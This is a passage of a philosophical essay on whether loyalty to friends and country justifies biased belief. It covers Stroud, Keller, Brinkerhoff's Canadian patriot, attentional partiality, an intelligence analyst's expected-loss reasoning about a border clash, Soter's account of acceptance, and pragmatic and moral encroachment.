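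Stroud thinks a good friend's opinion of Sam is more favourable than the evidence supports, even counting his ten years of considerate behaviour and the fact that a friend may know him better than strangers do. The friend would defend Sam in public anyway, and Stroud thinks it would be odd to do so while privately believing the worst. Instead, "you actually believe your own spin", as Stroud puts it in a line quoted in Mason's *Epistemic Partialism* (2023). The bias is supposed to be mild, so a friend who has seen proof that Sam behaved badly has to accept that he did.

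Stroud's main reason is that friendship rests partly on esteem for the friend's character, and we might lose that esteem if we believed every bad report. She adds that friendship is a commitment, so we don't reassess a friend's merits each time we hear some news.

Keller argues instead that favourable beliefs benefit the friend. In his example, Rebecca invites her friend Eric to hear her read her poems at a café. Eric is a regular there and knows the poetry is usually bad. Keller thinks Eric should not expect Rebecca's poems to be bad, though he would expect a stranger's to be, and that he should listen in a way that makes him more likely to admire them. His faith in her may give her confidence and make her work harder. Keller (2018), in *Belief for Someone Else's Sake*, adds that friendship serves needs we have because we are not fully virtuous. Few poets are perfectly steady, so most may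 need faith like Eric's.

Neither reason supports as much bias as it first seems to. Croce and Jope, in *Understanding Friendship*, ask what happens if Rebecca's poems really are mediocre. She is about to embarrass herself in front of a literary agent, so a caring friend might do better to lower her hopes than to share them. Similarly, if Sam did what the rumour says, then Sam, not the friend who believes it, has damaged the friendship. At best, then, the arguments favour a generous belief when it is true, and Eric cannot tell whether it is true without first judging the poems.

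Jason Kawall raises a related problem in *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013). A friendship doesn't need a biased belief that makes no difference to it, and if the friendship would collapse without the belief, the friend loves someone who is partly imaginary. Bias can also prevent friends from helping each other, since someone who always interprets a friend's behaviour kindly may be the last to notice that the friend drinks too much.

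### Does love require overestimation or only cause it?

Still, most of us do think well of the people we love, and would find it strange if our friends judged us as strangers do. In a 2018 paper (abstract on PhilPeople), Nomy Arpaly and Anna Brinkerhoff argue that friendship often causes people to overestimate each other, and that we mistake this common effect for part of what friendship is. Similarly, people in love often lose sleep, but a man can sleep soundly and still love his wife. Joey may be hurt because people who care about us overestimate us so often that a sober estimate looks like indifference.

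Arpaly and Brinkerhoff also argue that anyone who thinks only evidence can give us reasons for belief must deny that we have a duty to overestimate our friends. Eric's wish to help Rebecca gives him a reason to attend and to clap, but it isn't evidence that her poems are good. They also reject a weaker duty to become the kind of person who overestimates friends, because such a tendency would be hard to confine to the right occasions. Eric would overestimate Rebecca when she needed a warning as well as when she needed encouragement.

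Stroud cites psychological studies in which couples were happier when they had "positive illusions" about each other. Kawall points out that some of these studies had no independent measure of what the partners were like, and instead compared each person's rating of a partner with the partner's self-rating. If an abusive husband had destroyed a talented woman's confidence, she would rate herself low, and a friend who saw her talents accurately would count as having an illusion. Even if the illusions were real, the studies would show only that they make people happier, not that a good friend must have them.

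The same explanation may apply to patriotism. Love of country may often make people overestimate their country, although they could love it just as well without doing so. Having accurate beliefs would then not make someone a worse patriot. But this does little to defend patriotism against Keller, because he argues that patriots tend to deceive themselves, and patriotism can encourage self-deception without requiring it.

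### Why is Keller harder on patriots?

Keller thinks that letting loyalty shape one's beliefs does more damage in patriotism than in friendship. According to Kleinig's review of *The Limits of Loyalty*, he regards it as often harmless in friendship. He explains the difference by arguing that patriots do not choose their country and do not like to face where their loyalty comes from.

Lack of choice seems a poor way to distinguish patriotism from friendship, since many people became friends with whoever sat next to them at school. Friends, like patriots, also have to hide their motives from themselves. If Eric told himself that he admired his friend Rebecca's poems because this would help her, he would stop trusting his own admiration.

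There is a better reason to treat friendship and patriotism differently. Eric can remain Rebecca's friend even if he decides that the poems are dreadful, but Keller's patriot would stop being a patriot if she decided that her country was rotten. She therefore has a stronger motive to shade the evidence. Keller, who defends the friend's bias by its benefits, can give this reply, but Stroud cannot. If friendship depends on esteem for a friend's merits, as she thinks, then friends have the same motive as Keller's patriot and should be just as prone to bad faith.

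Patriotic bias also does more harm because so many people share it. Editors and strangers who don't share Eric's opinion of Rebecca's poems will soon correct it. But when millions of citizens share a mistake about their country, there may be nobody in its parliament or newspapers to correct them, and foreigners may suffer most. Flowerree contrasts Sandy, a baseball fan who believes that the Yankees will win because a good fan would believe it, with George, who believes that his country's war is just because a good patriot would believe it. George may help to get people killed, whereas Sandy risks only disappointment.

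Patriotic bias and bias in friendship differ in how much harm they tend to do, but both can be harmful. If a woman reports that Sam assaulted her, one of Sam's friends can do her serious harm by refusing to believe it. Kleinig rejects bias in both relationships. He thinks a friend with an unfavourable opinion should take care over whether, when and how to express it, but should not change the opinion itself. Keller is probably right that patriotic bias is usually worse, but the objections from Kawall and from Croce and Jope suggest that he is too lenient about bias in friendship.

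### The partial Canadian

In a 2026 paper in *Dialogue*, Brinkerhoff asks whether the case for bias in friendship extends to patriotism. She develops, but finally rejects, the view that a good patriot's beliefs about her country must be more favourable than an impartial observer's, even when they go beyond the evidence. This view is about what patriotism demands. Whether we have reason to meet those demands is a separate question, though Brinkerhoff assumes that we usually do, because attachments to particular people and places are central to a good life.

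She also proposes a test for what patriotism requires. A way of behaving is a plausible requirement if it generally and reliably strengthens love of the country or benefits the country, or if either result is generally impossible without it. Voting and paying taxes pass because they benefit the country.

Her example is a Canadian who believes that Canada's founding principles are fair, that its courts and police are just, and that its people are decent and look after the worst off. This woman likes to think about Canada's part in the Underground Railroad, which helped people escape slavery in the United States. She compares Canada with the United States mainly where the comparison favours Canada. She knows about the residential schools, which took Indigenous children from their families, and about the head tax on Chinese immigrants, but regards them as lapses in a generally faithful pursuit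 of justice. She does not despise foreigners, and she would believe well-documented reports of a scandal about a politician.

Keller describes patriots in bad faith in much the same way. Brinkerhoff asks whether these habits might still make the woman a better patriot.

Stroud's argument from esteem transfers easily to patriotism. People who think well of a country are more likely to admire it, and so more likely to love it. But favourable beliefs are only one source of love. Someone who flies home after an earthquake because she comes from there may love her country without any settled opinion of it.

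Keller's argument from benefit needs more adjustment. Eric's faith in Rebecca can encourage her, but a country cannot be encouraged by what a woman in Winnipeg privately thinks of Canada. Brinkerhoff therefore looks at what the belief leads her to do. A democracy relies on people who will vote, give blood in a crisis, accept taxes that mostly help others, and sometimes fight. They will do these things more willingly if they think the country is good. This is plausible as a generalisation, although favourable beliefs can also make people complacent. A citizen who overestimates the country's hospitals may see no need to volunteer in one.

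Brinkerhoff also mentions the intuition that something is off about a patriot who does not think highly of her country. One could object that a soldier with a low opinion of his country may still be an excellent patriot. She replies that he may fall short in one respect and make up for it in others, like a soldier who forgets to vote but fights bravely. The reply is fair, but forgetting to vote is a failure because democracies need voters. We would still have to show that democracies also need people to hold beliefs that go beyond the evidence.

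### Holding Canada together

Brinkerhoff's third argument has no counterpart in friendship. It concerns what holds a country together when its people do not share a national culture, and it draws on the Canadian philosophers Will Kymlicka and Charles Taylor. Kymlicka distinguishes polyethnic countries, whose diversity comes mostly from immigration, from multinational ones, which contain several historical communities with their own languages and cultures. Canada is both, and its historical communities include English-speaking Canadians, the French-speaking Québécois and many Indigenous peoples.

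In a country with one national culture, that culture can make people willing to sacrifice something for strangers. Canada has to find another source of this willingness. Because Québec could in principle leave, Canadians also need an answer to what Taylor calls an existential question, "Why Canada?"

Kymlicka argues that shared principles don't provide the answer. The values of English- and French-speaking Canadians have converged over time, yet Québec nationalism has, if anything, grown stronger. The Québécois can reasonably assume that a state of their own would respect the same principles.

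Brinkerhoff suggests that a widely shared belief in Canada's goodness might work better. Supporters of a team feel some solidarity merely because they love the same thing. If most Canadians thought Canada was good and worth preserving, they would have something in common even if some admired its health service and others its bilingualism. They would also have a democratic reason to stay together.

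Kymlicka's objection to shared principles seems to count against this proposal as well. A woman in Montréal can think that Canada is a good country and that an independent Québec would be just as good. She is more likely to want Québec to stay in Canada if she is fond of Canada in particular, but thinking well of the country does not guarantee that she will be fond of it.

Favourable beliefs also need not be biased. Canada is by most standards a good country to live in, and Canadians could agree on this by looking at the evidence. They would need bias only if an honest view of Canada were too bleak to unite them. The country's unity would then depend on people not finding out the truth, and good historical research would put it at risk.

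### When patriots need accurate beliefs

The more serious of Brinkerhoff's two objections to the view is that biased beliefs often fail her test, because they weaken other people's love of the country or make the country harder to improve.

Suppose most Canadians think of the residential schools as a sad mistake that ended long ago. A woman whose mother was taken to one may reasonably conclude that her compatriots do not take her family's suffering seriously. She may distrust the country and ask why she should make sacrifices for it. The belief that helps the others keep loving Canada makes it harder for her to love it. Brinkerhoff compares this to telling someone in pain that everything happens for a reason, which can be infuriating even when the speaker means well.

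Biased beliefs also hinder reform. Indigenous Canadians still have worse health and education than other Canadians, largely because of how Canada treated their communities in the past. Officials who misjudge the causes will probably choose the wrong remedies, and voters who underestimate the harm will not demand any. Canadians broadly agree that equality is one of the country's aims, so a patriot who sees the inequality clearly is better able to help Canada achieve that aim.

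Brinkerhoff makes a similar argument about conflicts between Canada's national groups. Many people in Québec want to protect the French language and want the province to have powers that others lack. Bill 96, for instance, regulates which languages people may use in various dealings with businesses and the government. Many other Canadians think such measures conflict with individual rights or the equality of the provinces. An English speaker who sees the quarrel as part of Canada's charming cultural mosaic will not understand why anyone is angry. A belief that was supposed to unite the country may therefore keep people from seeing the disagreements most likely to break it up.

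A defender of patriotic bias could answer that patriots should be biased when it helps and impartial when it doesn't, but they may need to be both about the same thing. Believing that Canada remained just at its core despite its treatment of Indigenous peoples might help sustain a woman's love of the country. When a neighbour talks about his years in a residential school, it might be better for her to believe that this treatment shows Canada was unjust at its core. She would have to be 80% confident in Canada's basic justice at breakfast, 30% while he was talking and 80% again by dinner, even if he told her nothing she hadn't already heard.

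Hardly anyone can do this, because whether Canada is just does not depend on who is present. She might try to hold both beliefs at once, but she would contradict herself and have to avoid noticing it.

Even if she could change her beliefs at will, she would have to know when to do it, which is the difficulty Croce and Jope find in Eric's case. To recognise the subjects on which she ought to be impartial, she must already know roughly where Canada has been unjust, and her bias makes that harder to see. She could restrict her bias to harmless subjects such as hockey, but then it would do little to make her pay her taxes or keep Québec in Canada.

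### Hockey and butter tarts

Brinkerhoff also objects that much of what patriots love is not good or bad enough to be a matter of favourable belief. Canadians are fond of hockey, butter tarts, the maple leaf and the word "eh". None of these makes Canada more just or better governed. A Canadian may believe that butter tarts are delicious, but a visitor may believe the same without loving Canada.

She borrows an explanation from David Velleman's account of love between people. Velleman thinks love responds to a value every person has, but that we can see this value only in some people, through particulars such as how they walk or what makes them laugh. A country's customs might work the same way, letting its people see value that foreigners miss. Orwell's remarks on solid breakfasts and red pillar-boxes fit this well.

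Patriots might need both favourable beliefs and a fondness for butter tarts, so the objection does not refute the view that they need such beliefs. But it does suggest that love of country depends less on belief than those who hold that view suppose.

### Attention instead of belief

Brinkerhoff proposes instead that patriotism requires attentional partiality, which means paying more attention to the country's good features than to its bad ones, whatever one believes about it. She presents this account as a sketch, having already proposed an attentional account of friendship in 2022. Others would replace favourable belief with something different. *Reframing Epistemic Partiality*, for example, argues that what we owe our friends is acceptance.

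Two Canadians might agree about every event in their country's history but differ in what they usually think about. One thinks about the health service and the Rocky Mountains, while the other thinks about the residential schools. Brinkerhoff would expect the first to feel more affection for Canada, to be more hopeful about it and to be readier to help. If so, attention can have most of the effects that favourable beliefs were supposed to have. An account based on attention also fits hockey and butter tarts, which people can enjoy thinking about without any opinion of their merits.

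Attention is also much easier to switch than belief. When her neighbour starts talking about his school, the first woman can give him her full attention without changing her mind about anything, then go back to thinking about the mountains. Brinkerhoff accepts that patriots must sometimes switch their attention in this way, since otherwise her objections to biased belief would apply to biased attention too.

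### Can attention stay tilted without tilting belief?

The two Canadians agree about the facts because we have imagined them that way. In real life, what people attend to affects what they learn and remember, and so what they believe.

Kawall gives an example of harmless selective attention. In a pub, a whisky drinker notices the bottles and a beer drinker notices the taps. Both form true beliefs, and the whisky drinker goes wrong only if he concludes that the pub has hardly any beer. Similarly, because Eric is Rebecca's friend, he may notice a clever metaphor in her poem that he would have missed in a stranger's. But if he notices ten strengths and no weaknesses, when he would have noticed five of each in a stranger's poem, his overall verdict will probably be wrong.

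A patriot can easily make this kind of mistake. Suppose her country's history contains 50 creditable episodes and 50 shameful ones. Because she dwells on the good ones, she remembers 80% of them and only 40% of the bad ones. She can then recall 40 good episodes and 20 bad ones, all of which really happened. If she judges by what she remembers, she will think her country has behaved well two-thirds of the time, when the true figure is half.

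Croce and Jope describe a football fan, Nina, with a similar problem. She never believes anything without sufficient evidence, but she checks unwelcome claims about her team more strictly than welcome ones. Each of her beliefs is reasonable, yet together they give too flattering a picture of the team. Croce and Jope think she should be uneasy once she realises how she formed it. Nina's fault is her uneven standards, but selective attention can produce the same kind of picture.

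If the patriot knew exactly how her memory was biased, she could correct for it. She remembers bad episodes half as often as good ones, so she could count each bad one twice and arrive at 40 of each. But people rarely know exactly how their memories are biased. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found in the 1970s that we judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has spent years thinking about her country's best moments will recall them easily.

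A patriot can partly protect herself by separating what she enjoys thinking about from what she consults to answer a question. Wedding speeches flatter the groom and leave out his debts, so a sensible guest would not rely on them when deciding whether to lend him money. Similarly, a Canadian can spend the first of July thinking about hockey and the Rockies, but if she later has to vote on compensation for former pupils of the residential schools, she should read the evidence as an outsider would. Brinkerhoff's proposal seems defensible as advice about celebration and daydreaming, but dangerous to follow when choosing what to read before an election.

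A patriot who wants to see her country accurately needs to look for bad news regularly, perhaps by subscribing to a newspaper that annoys her. If she attends to injustice only when it is striking, she may miss some of it, because what strikes us depends partly on what we are used to noticing. A report on page nine about a distant reserve without clean water is easier to ignore than a neighbour describing his childhood across the kitchen table, especially for someone used to thinking about pleasanter things.

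Tilted attention need not involve bad faith. A woman who says "I know about the schools, but today I would rather think about hockey" is hiding nothing from herself. But self-deception often begins with attention. When the man saw a headline about a massacre by his country's army and turned the page, he did only what a patriot with tilted attention might do. He went wrong that evening, when he told his family that our soldiers do not do such things. An honest patriot who had turned the same page would have to admit that she hadn't read the story.

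## Can loyalty guide action and leave belief to the evidence?

A patriot who skips a story about her own army and admits she hasn't read it has let loyalty affect what she did but not what she claims to know. Perhaps patriots could always live this way, letting loyalty influence what they aim at, how hard they work, what they say and which subjects they look into, while basing their beliefs on evidence alone. If this separation view works, a patriot can give her country a great deal without deceiving herself about it.

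Laura Soter's *Reframing Epistemic Partiality* describes the same position about friends and calls it simple evidentialism. In Soter's example, Mateo's best friend Shelby may have cheated in a statistics exam. A reliable teaching assistant saw her staring at her inner arm, which now has a smudge of ink on it. She has cheated once before and lied about it, and she did much better in this exam than in earlier ones. A simple evidentialist thinks Mateo can still stand up for Shelby but should believe that she probably cheated, because his evidence points that way and their friendship has no bearing on whether she did it.

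### Loyalty as conduct

This view fits Kleinig's honest friend, who takes care over whether, when and how to voice a low opinion but does not change it. The idea comes from a wider disagreement with Keller about what loyalty is. Keller treats loyalty as an attitude that shows itself in conduct, whereas Kleinig, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, treats it mainly as perseverance in doing what a relationship calls for when it would suit us better not to. He thinks biased belief is a much less pressing problem on this account. A man who gets up at two in the morning to fetch a friend whose car has broken down is loyal, whatever he thinks of the friend's driving. Kleinig's *Loyalty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a lawyer who works zealously for a client without any warm feelings.

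Suppose a woman believes that her country's army probably fired first in a border clash. At the funeral of a soldier who died there, she says nothing about it to his parents. She raises it privately with a government minister before she considers writing to a newspaper. If a parliamentary committee asks her what she thinks, she tells them. Her loyalty affects what she says on each occasion but doesn't change what she believes.

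Loyal people may not be this deliberate. The encyclopedia entry discusses Ashley Purdy's argument that a loyal person typically acts as soon as she sees that something would help, and resists thinking again. Kleinig replies that she acts quickly because she trusts the other person, and that such trust normally rests on a judgment that the person is trustworthy. Most of us would help a friend move house without asking questions, but a request to help move a body ought to slow us down, because it throws doubt on that judgment.

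### What loyalty can change

The analyst who had to say which army fired first shows how the separation is supposed to work. If she weighs her three reports honestly, she puts the chance that her own army fired first at two-thirds. Her government can concede, in which case her country will lose 10 arbitrary units through compensation and reduced standing. Or it can contest the claim by refusing to accept blame until an international investigation has taken place. If it contests, her country will lose 12 units and the neighbour 6 if her army did fire first, and neither will lose anything if it didn't.

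If she contests, her country therefore loses 8 on average (two-thirds of 12) and the neighbour loses 4 (two-thirds of 6). The total is 12, compared with 10 if she concedes, so she should concede if she cares equally about both countries. Now suppose she gives her own country's losses triple weight. The weighted loss is then 30 if she concedes and 28 (3 × 8 + 4) if she contests, so she should contest. Her loyalty has changed her choice without changing the probability. An impartial critic may object that she has no right to weigh the losses so unequally, but he can't accuse her of deceiving herself.

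Suppose instead that her country would lose only 6 by conceding, perhaps because the neighbour has offered to settle quietly. The honest patriot still counts her own country's losses triple, so she puts the loss from conceding at 18 and from contesting at 28, and she concedes. But the analyst who discounted each report out of loyalty thinks there is only a 30% chance that her army fired first. She puts the loss from contesting at 30% of 42, or 12.6, which is less than 18, so she advises the minister to contest.

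| Cost of conceding | Weight on her country's losses | Chance her army fired first | Conceding, as she counts it | Contesting, as she counts it | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2/3 | 10 | 12 | Concede |
| 10 | 3 | 2/3 | 30 | 28 | Contest |
| 6 | 3 | 2/3 | 18 | 28 | Concede |
| 6 | 3 | 30% | 18 | 12.6 | Contest |

Her advice harms her country by her own standard. Even someone who cared nothing for the neighbour should have conceded, because her country loses 8 on average by contesting and 6 by conceding. She has in effect counted her loyalty twice, once in the weights, where it belongs on this view, and again in the probability.

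A biased belief does not always do harm. When the loss from conceding is 10, both the honest analyst and the biased one recommend contesting. When it is 6, they disagree, because the two options have equal expected losses at a probability of about 43% and their estimates fall on opposite sides of that figure. But an analyst seldom knows which decisions people will later base on her estimate, so she can't limit her bias to the decisions it won't harm.

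She could also err in the other direction. If she was so anxious not to seem partisan that she put the chance at 90%, she would concede even when conceding meant a loss of 10, and her country would again do worse by her own standard.

### The friend who is good at faking it

Stroud says it would be odd to defend Sam while privately believing the worst of him, which is also an objection to the separation view. In a passage Mason quotes, Stroud denies that a good friend shows this kind of "split" between behaviour and belief. Keller similarly says you want a friend who is on your side, "not one who's good at faking it".

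Many people seem to think that loyalty to a friend should affect belief too. *Reframing Epistemic Partiality* cites research by Cusimano and Lombrozo in which participants said that a close friend should be more optimistic about someone's wrongdoing than the participants themselves thought the evidence rationally permitted. This shows that the view that loyalty should guide only action does not capture everyone's idea of friendship, though people may expect things of friends that friends do not owe them.

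Mason suggests that Keller offers a false choice, since we can support friends publicly and criticise them privately without being inauthentic. That depends on what we say in public. If Mateo tells the whole class that Shelby is innocent, and privately assumes she is guilty, he is faking. But he might instead say things he believes: that she has told people she studied hard, that nobody could read what was on her arm, and that she deserves a hearing. A patriot can likewise insist on a proper investigation of the border clash and make sure her army's soldiers get to give their side, while thinking they probably fired first.

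A patriot who leaves belief to the evidence doesn't have to be cold inside. In *Friendship and Epistemic Norms*, Kawall argues that hopes, fears and desires can express all the partiality we owe our friends. He thinks Eric should expect Rebecca's poems to be poor, but feel sad about it, worry about her and hope he is wrong. A bad friend would be indifferent or look forward to her failure. Similarly, the patriot can dread what the investigation will find and feel ashamed if it confirms her fears. She may hope for one thing and believe another, as people often do while waiting for a medical result.

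Stroud's objection is also weaker for countries than for friends. Shelby might be hurt to discover what Mateo really thinks, but a country cannot be hurt in that way. A soldier's parents could be, which is a reason to be tactful at the funeral.

### How loyalty gets into belief anyway

It is hard to keep loyalty out of belief. Warman (2019), in *The Epistemology and Ethics of Epistemic Partiality in Friendship*, lists several ways loyalty influences what we believe about our friends. We look for evidence that favours them, avoid evidence that challenges our view of them, and require more evidence to believe something bad about them than something good. Similarly, the analyst might request a history of the neighbour's ceasefire violations and never think to request one of her own army's. She might have two laboratories test the unwelcome sound recording but accept the welcome one untested.

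The separation view cannot rule all this out, because it allows loyalty to influence what people look into. Even someone who weighs every piece of evidence correctly can go wrong by choosing when to stop looking. Suppose that the analyst's army did fire first, that she starts out thinking either side equally likely to have done so, and that she can read up to five independent reports, each of which has a two-in-three chance of being right. If she always reads all five, they will wrongly favour her army on balance 21% of the time. If she instead stops as soon as the reports she has read favour her army on balance, this will happen 44% of the time.

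Whenever she stops early, she is 67% confident that her army did not fire first. That is the right figure for the evidence she has, so an evidentialist has no complaint about her belief. But because she stops looking when she likes the answer, if her army did fire first, she is about twice as likely to conclude that it is probably innocent as she would be if she read everything.

So the view needs some rule about inquiry as well as belief. Philosophers disagree about how much inquiry to demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) lists among the field's questions whether we are ever, or always, obliged to seek out all the available evidence. Always requiring this would be too much, since nobody would finish a report. A more modest rule is that the analyst should decide how many reports to read, and how to check them, before she knows what they conclude,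 and should do the same when the accused army is foreign. Loyalty could still lead her to study this border rather than one on another continent.

Kawall thinks it can be reasonable to check some claims more carefully than others. Stroud had pointed out that a good friend applies extra scrutiny only in the direction of finding the friend innocent. Kawall compares the friend to Claire, who has a severe peanut allergy. Other customers at a bakery are satisfied when an assistant says the cakes contain no peanuts, but Claire asks whether the same machines handle peanuts and whether there has ever been any contamination. Her scrutiny is also one-sided, and nobody thinks she is irrational. Kawall suggests that if a belief needs a justification of at least 0.90 (on a scale where 1 is certainty) to count as knowledge, a friend might require 0.95 before believing something damning, provided she believes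 it by 0.98.

This works better for people who can suspend judgment than for those who have to give a probability. Claire can leave the cake on the counter without deciding whether it contains peanuts. But the minister wants to know how likely it is that the army fired first, and if the analyst's honest estimate is two-thirds, the analyst can't say one-third while waiting for stronger evidence.

Claire is also checking for what she fears, while a loyal analyst is tempted to check for what she hopes. When conceding means a loss of 6 for the analyst's country, and she counts her country's losses triple, wrongly contesting adds 24 to her loss (42, against 18 for conceding), while wrongly conceding adds only 18. If she took as much care of her country as Claire takes of herself, she would look hardest at the evidence that her army was innocent.

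### Does a patriot need the belief?

Keller would probably say that the separation view leaves out what makes someone a patriot. A lawyer can serve a client she thinks is guilty, because she does not need to think well of him. But Keller's patriot needs to believe that her country deserves her loyalty, so acting loyally is not enough.

The analyst, however, can accept that her army fired first and still think her country is fundamentally decent. The separation view is therefore most convincing for particular questions of fact, including many that governments act on.

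Loyalty is harder to keep separate from the belief that the country is decent. If the analyst gives her country's losses triple weight because these are the people she has lived and worked with, nothing she learns about the border gives her a reason to reduce that weight. If she does it because she believes her country is a force for good, evidence that it isn't would be a reason to reduce the weight, and she has the motive Keller describes to resist that evidence.

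Kleinig accepts something like this. In his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that our loyalty to a thing usually implies a judgment that its values are compatible with our own. If they turn out not to be, we have reason either to try to change it or to leave, options the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Kleinig also replies to Keller that it may be psychologically harder to question a loyalty we never chose, but we may have as much reason to question our patriotism when our country behaves badly as to question a friendship when a friend does.

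That is true, but Keller's argument concerns what patriots are disposed to do, and people often fail to do what they have reason to do. Kleinig also concedes part of Keller's case when he admits that unchosen loyalties are harder to question. The two may not disagree much. Keller reports that in Kleinig's 2014 book, Kleinig thought real conflicts between good friendship and responsible belief would be rare, and would come from "trust" rather than "credulity". Keller replied that his view was not so different, since both think loyalty is good only in the right ways and at the right times.

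### Accepting without believing

Loyalty may require something between outward conduct and belief, if conduct alone seems too little and belief should follow the evidence. In *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief*, Soter proposes that acceptance can play much of the role that others assign to belief. On the classic definition, to accept a claim is to take it "as a premise in practical deliberation and action". A lawyer, for example, may be fairly sure that her client is guilty but prepare the case on the premise that he is innocent.

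*Reframing Epistemic Partiality* explains how this might work in the mind. Beliefs normally guide our thoughts without any effort. If Mateo believes that Shelby cheated, he will tend to expect her to cheat again, remember the last time she did it and wonder why she would do it. To accept her innocence, he has to notice these thoughts and block them. Instead, he remembers how determined she was to do well, and he gives her an important part in their next group project. If he considers the evidence, he still believes that she probably cheated.

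Soter compares this with controlling an emotion. A parent may have good reason to be angry with a child and also good reason not to let the anger govern what she says or how she thinks about him. She does not have to persuade herself that he did nothing wrong. In both cases the effort must last as long as the feeling or belief does, and people sometimes fail. If Mateo is tired or drunk, he may let slip what he thinks of the evidence.

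This gives Soter an answer to Stroud. A friend who only acts the part could always give himself away with a careless remark, because his private thoughts all contradict how he acts. Mateo has changed most of his private thoughts as well as his behavior. He could even tell Shelby that the evidence looks bad, but that because she is his friend he won't let it determine how he thinks of her or treats her. Soter claims only that acceptance is the best way to respond to both friendship and evidence if they do conflict, not that we owe it to our friends.

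A patriot could use acceptance too. A diplomat who doubts that both armies acted in good faith might still open peace talks on that assumption, because the talks would fail without it. She has hidden nothing from herself, unlike the man who told his family that our soldiers do not do such things.

In the border case, however, acceptance could do as much harm as self-deception. If the analyst accepts that her army did not fire first, and advises the minister on that premise, contesting will seem to carry no loss, so she will recommend it even when conceding would mean a loss of only 6. Her country then suffers the same loss as if she had talked herself into the belief, even though she knew better. Her government asked for her estimate so that it could make a decision, and acceptance keeps what she actually believes from guiding that decision.

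Soter allows for this by letting acceptance vary with the occasion. Mateo can accept Shelby's innocence when she needs support and set that acceptance aside when she needs frank advice. This is an advantage over biased belief, which he could not turn on and off. But it means that people who advise a government should hardly ever accept comforting claims about the country while they are advising it.

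Acceptance can also turn into belief over the years, much as tilted attention can. Soter admits that the line between acceptance and belief may blur, but is not very worried, because the new beliefs form in the ordinary way, from a person's evidence and how she understands it. Any errors will also tend to favour the friend, which people who sympathise with bias in friendship should not mind.

A neighbouring country would object to a patriot's bias about which army fired first in a border dispute, because if she wrongly clears her own army, she wrongly blames theirs. Mason notes that philosophers who defend bias towards friends have not considered whether they would also allow bias against enemies, and calls the possibility somewhat alarming. In a border dispute, it is hard to favour one side without being biased against the other. And if a patriot comes to believe her army is innocent and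 forgets that she once decided not to dwell on the evidence, she ends up very close to what Keller calls bad faith, even though she was honest with herself at first.

### When other people rely on her word

Even if acceptance involves no self-deception, it might mislead others. Mateo can be open with Shelby about what he is doing. But if the examination board asks him whether she cheated, he might say no because he has accepted that she didn't, when the board wanted his assessment of the evidence.

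Lawyers avoid this problem because everyone in court knows their job, so a jury does not treat a closing speech as the lawyer's own opinion of her client. People hear a government spokesman in roughly the same way, although some will believe him. But when an intelligence analyst says that her army did not fire first, listeners assume she believes it, and they assume the same of a historian or a doctor reporting on how prisoners died.

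*Reframing Epistemic Partiality* accepts that other people's interests can outweigh a friend's. If the accusation against a friend were sexual assault instead of cheating, accepting his innocence could seriously harm the victim. Wang (2024), in *Ethics of Acceptance and Its Rational Dynamics*, builds on Soter's work and argues that acceptance needs evidential norms of its own, because people who don't give evidence due weight can fail to achieve their moral aim. If the diplomat, whose aim is peace, went on accepting the other side's good faith despite reports that it was moving artillery to the border, she would endanger the people she hoped to protect.

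A reasonable test for speech is whether the speaker could reveal her own estimate without defeating the purpose of what she says. The diplomat could probably say, "I have my doubts, but let us proceed as if we both meant well", and the talks would survive. But if the analyst wrote that her army did not fire first, she would defeat her purpose by adding that she thinks there is a two-thirds chance it did. Her statement is dishonest if it works only because the minister does not know what she thinks, however sincerely she is committed to her country.

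Silence can fail the same test. Kleinig's friend may choose whether to speak, but an analyst's job leaves her much less choice. If she wrote a report that listed the darkness, the allied service's past mistakes and the slow clock but left out her estimate, every sentence would be true, yet the minister would conclude that the army was probably innocent. If she said nothing at the soldier's funeral about who fired first, nobody would draw a conclusion from it.

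## Can high stakes justify believing well of one's country?

The grief of a dead soldier's parents gives the analyst a good reason to keep quiet at his funeral about who fired first, but on the separation view it has no bearing on what she should believe. Some philosophers disagree, because they think how harmful a mistake would be can affect how much evidence a belief needs. If they are right, a patriot could say that she needs unusually strong evidence to believe a charge against her own army because such a charge is so serious. She would be openly applying a higher standard, whereas Keller's patriot interprets the evidence with a bias that she hides from herself.

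Some philosophers hold that the stakes of a belief can affect whether it is justified. This view is called pragmatic encroachment when the stakes are practical and moral encroachment when they are moral. Evidentialists reject it because they think justification depends on evidence alone.

### Two trips to the bank

The standard example comes from Keith DeRose, and Fantl and McGrath use it to introduce the view in *Pragmatic Encroachment*. On a Friday afternoon, Keith and his wife drive to the bank to deposit their pay and find long queues. Keith was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he suggests coming back tomorrow. In the low-stakes version, it hardly matters when they deposit the money, and he says he knows the bank will be open. In the high-stakes version, they have just written a large cheque that will bounce unless the money is in by Monday, and his wife reminds him that banks change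 their hours. Now he says he doesn't know and had better go in and make sure. Both answers sound right, although he is relying on the same memory in both cases.

Jason Stanley concluded in 2005 that whether a person knows something depends partly on what is at stake for him. DeRose himself thought only the meaning of the word "know" shifts. Fantl and McGrath agree with Stanley, but they want an argument that doesn't depend on how two conversations sound. They assume that knowledge does not require certainty, so Keith knows in the low-stakes version that the bank will be open. If stakes made no difference, he would know it in the high-stakes version too, and he could work out that coming back tomorrow will turn out best. Someone who knows which option will turn out best should take it. But Keith should obviously join the queue, so in the high-stakes version he does not know that the bank will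 be open.

They admit that this has an odd consequence. A tourist who had read one good newspaper story could know which army fired first, while an analyst who had read the same story and much more did not know, because a war might depend on her answer.

### Guests and waiters

In *Morality Does Not Encroach*, Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) retell the true story that is the best-known case for moral encroachment. The African American historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party at the Cosmos Club in Washington to celebrate his Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman at the club assumed from his race that he was staff and demanded that he fetch her coat. If nearly all the black men there on a usual day were staff, the evidence may have supported her belief quite well. Tamar Gendler took the case to show that evidential and moral requirements can conflict. Defenders of moral encroachment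 reply that because her belief risked wronging Franklin, she needed more evidence than the statistics to justify it.

They explain the effect in different ways. Babic and Johnson King (2023), in *Moral Encroachment under Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a sports shop whose staff wear no uniform. Drawing on Renée Bolinger's work, they suggest that a young person of colour could complain if a customer took them for an employee because of their race, but not if the customer did so after seeing them hang clothes on a rack. Sarah Moss proposes that we should keep in mind that any individual may be an exception to a true statistic. If our evidence can't rule that out, we don't know that the individual fits the statistic.

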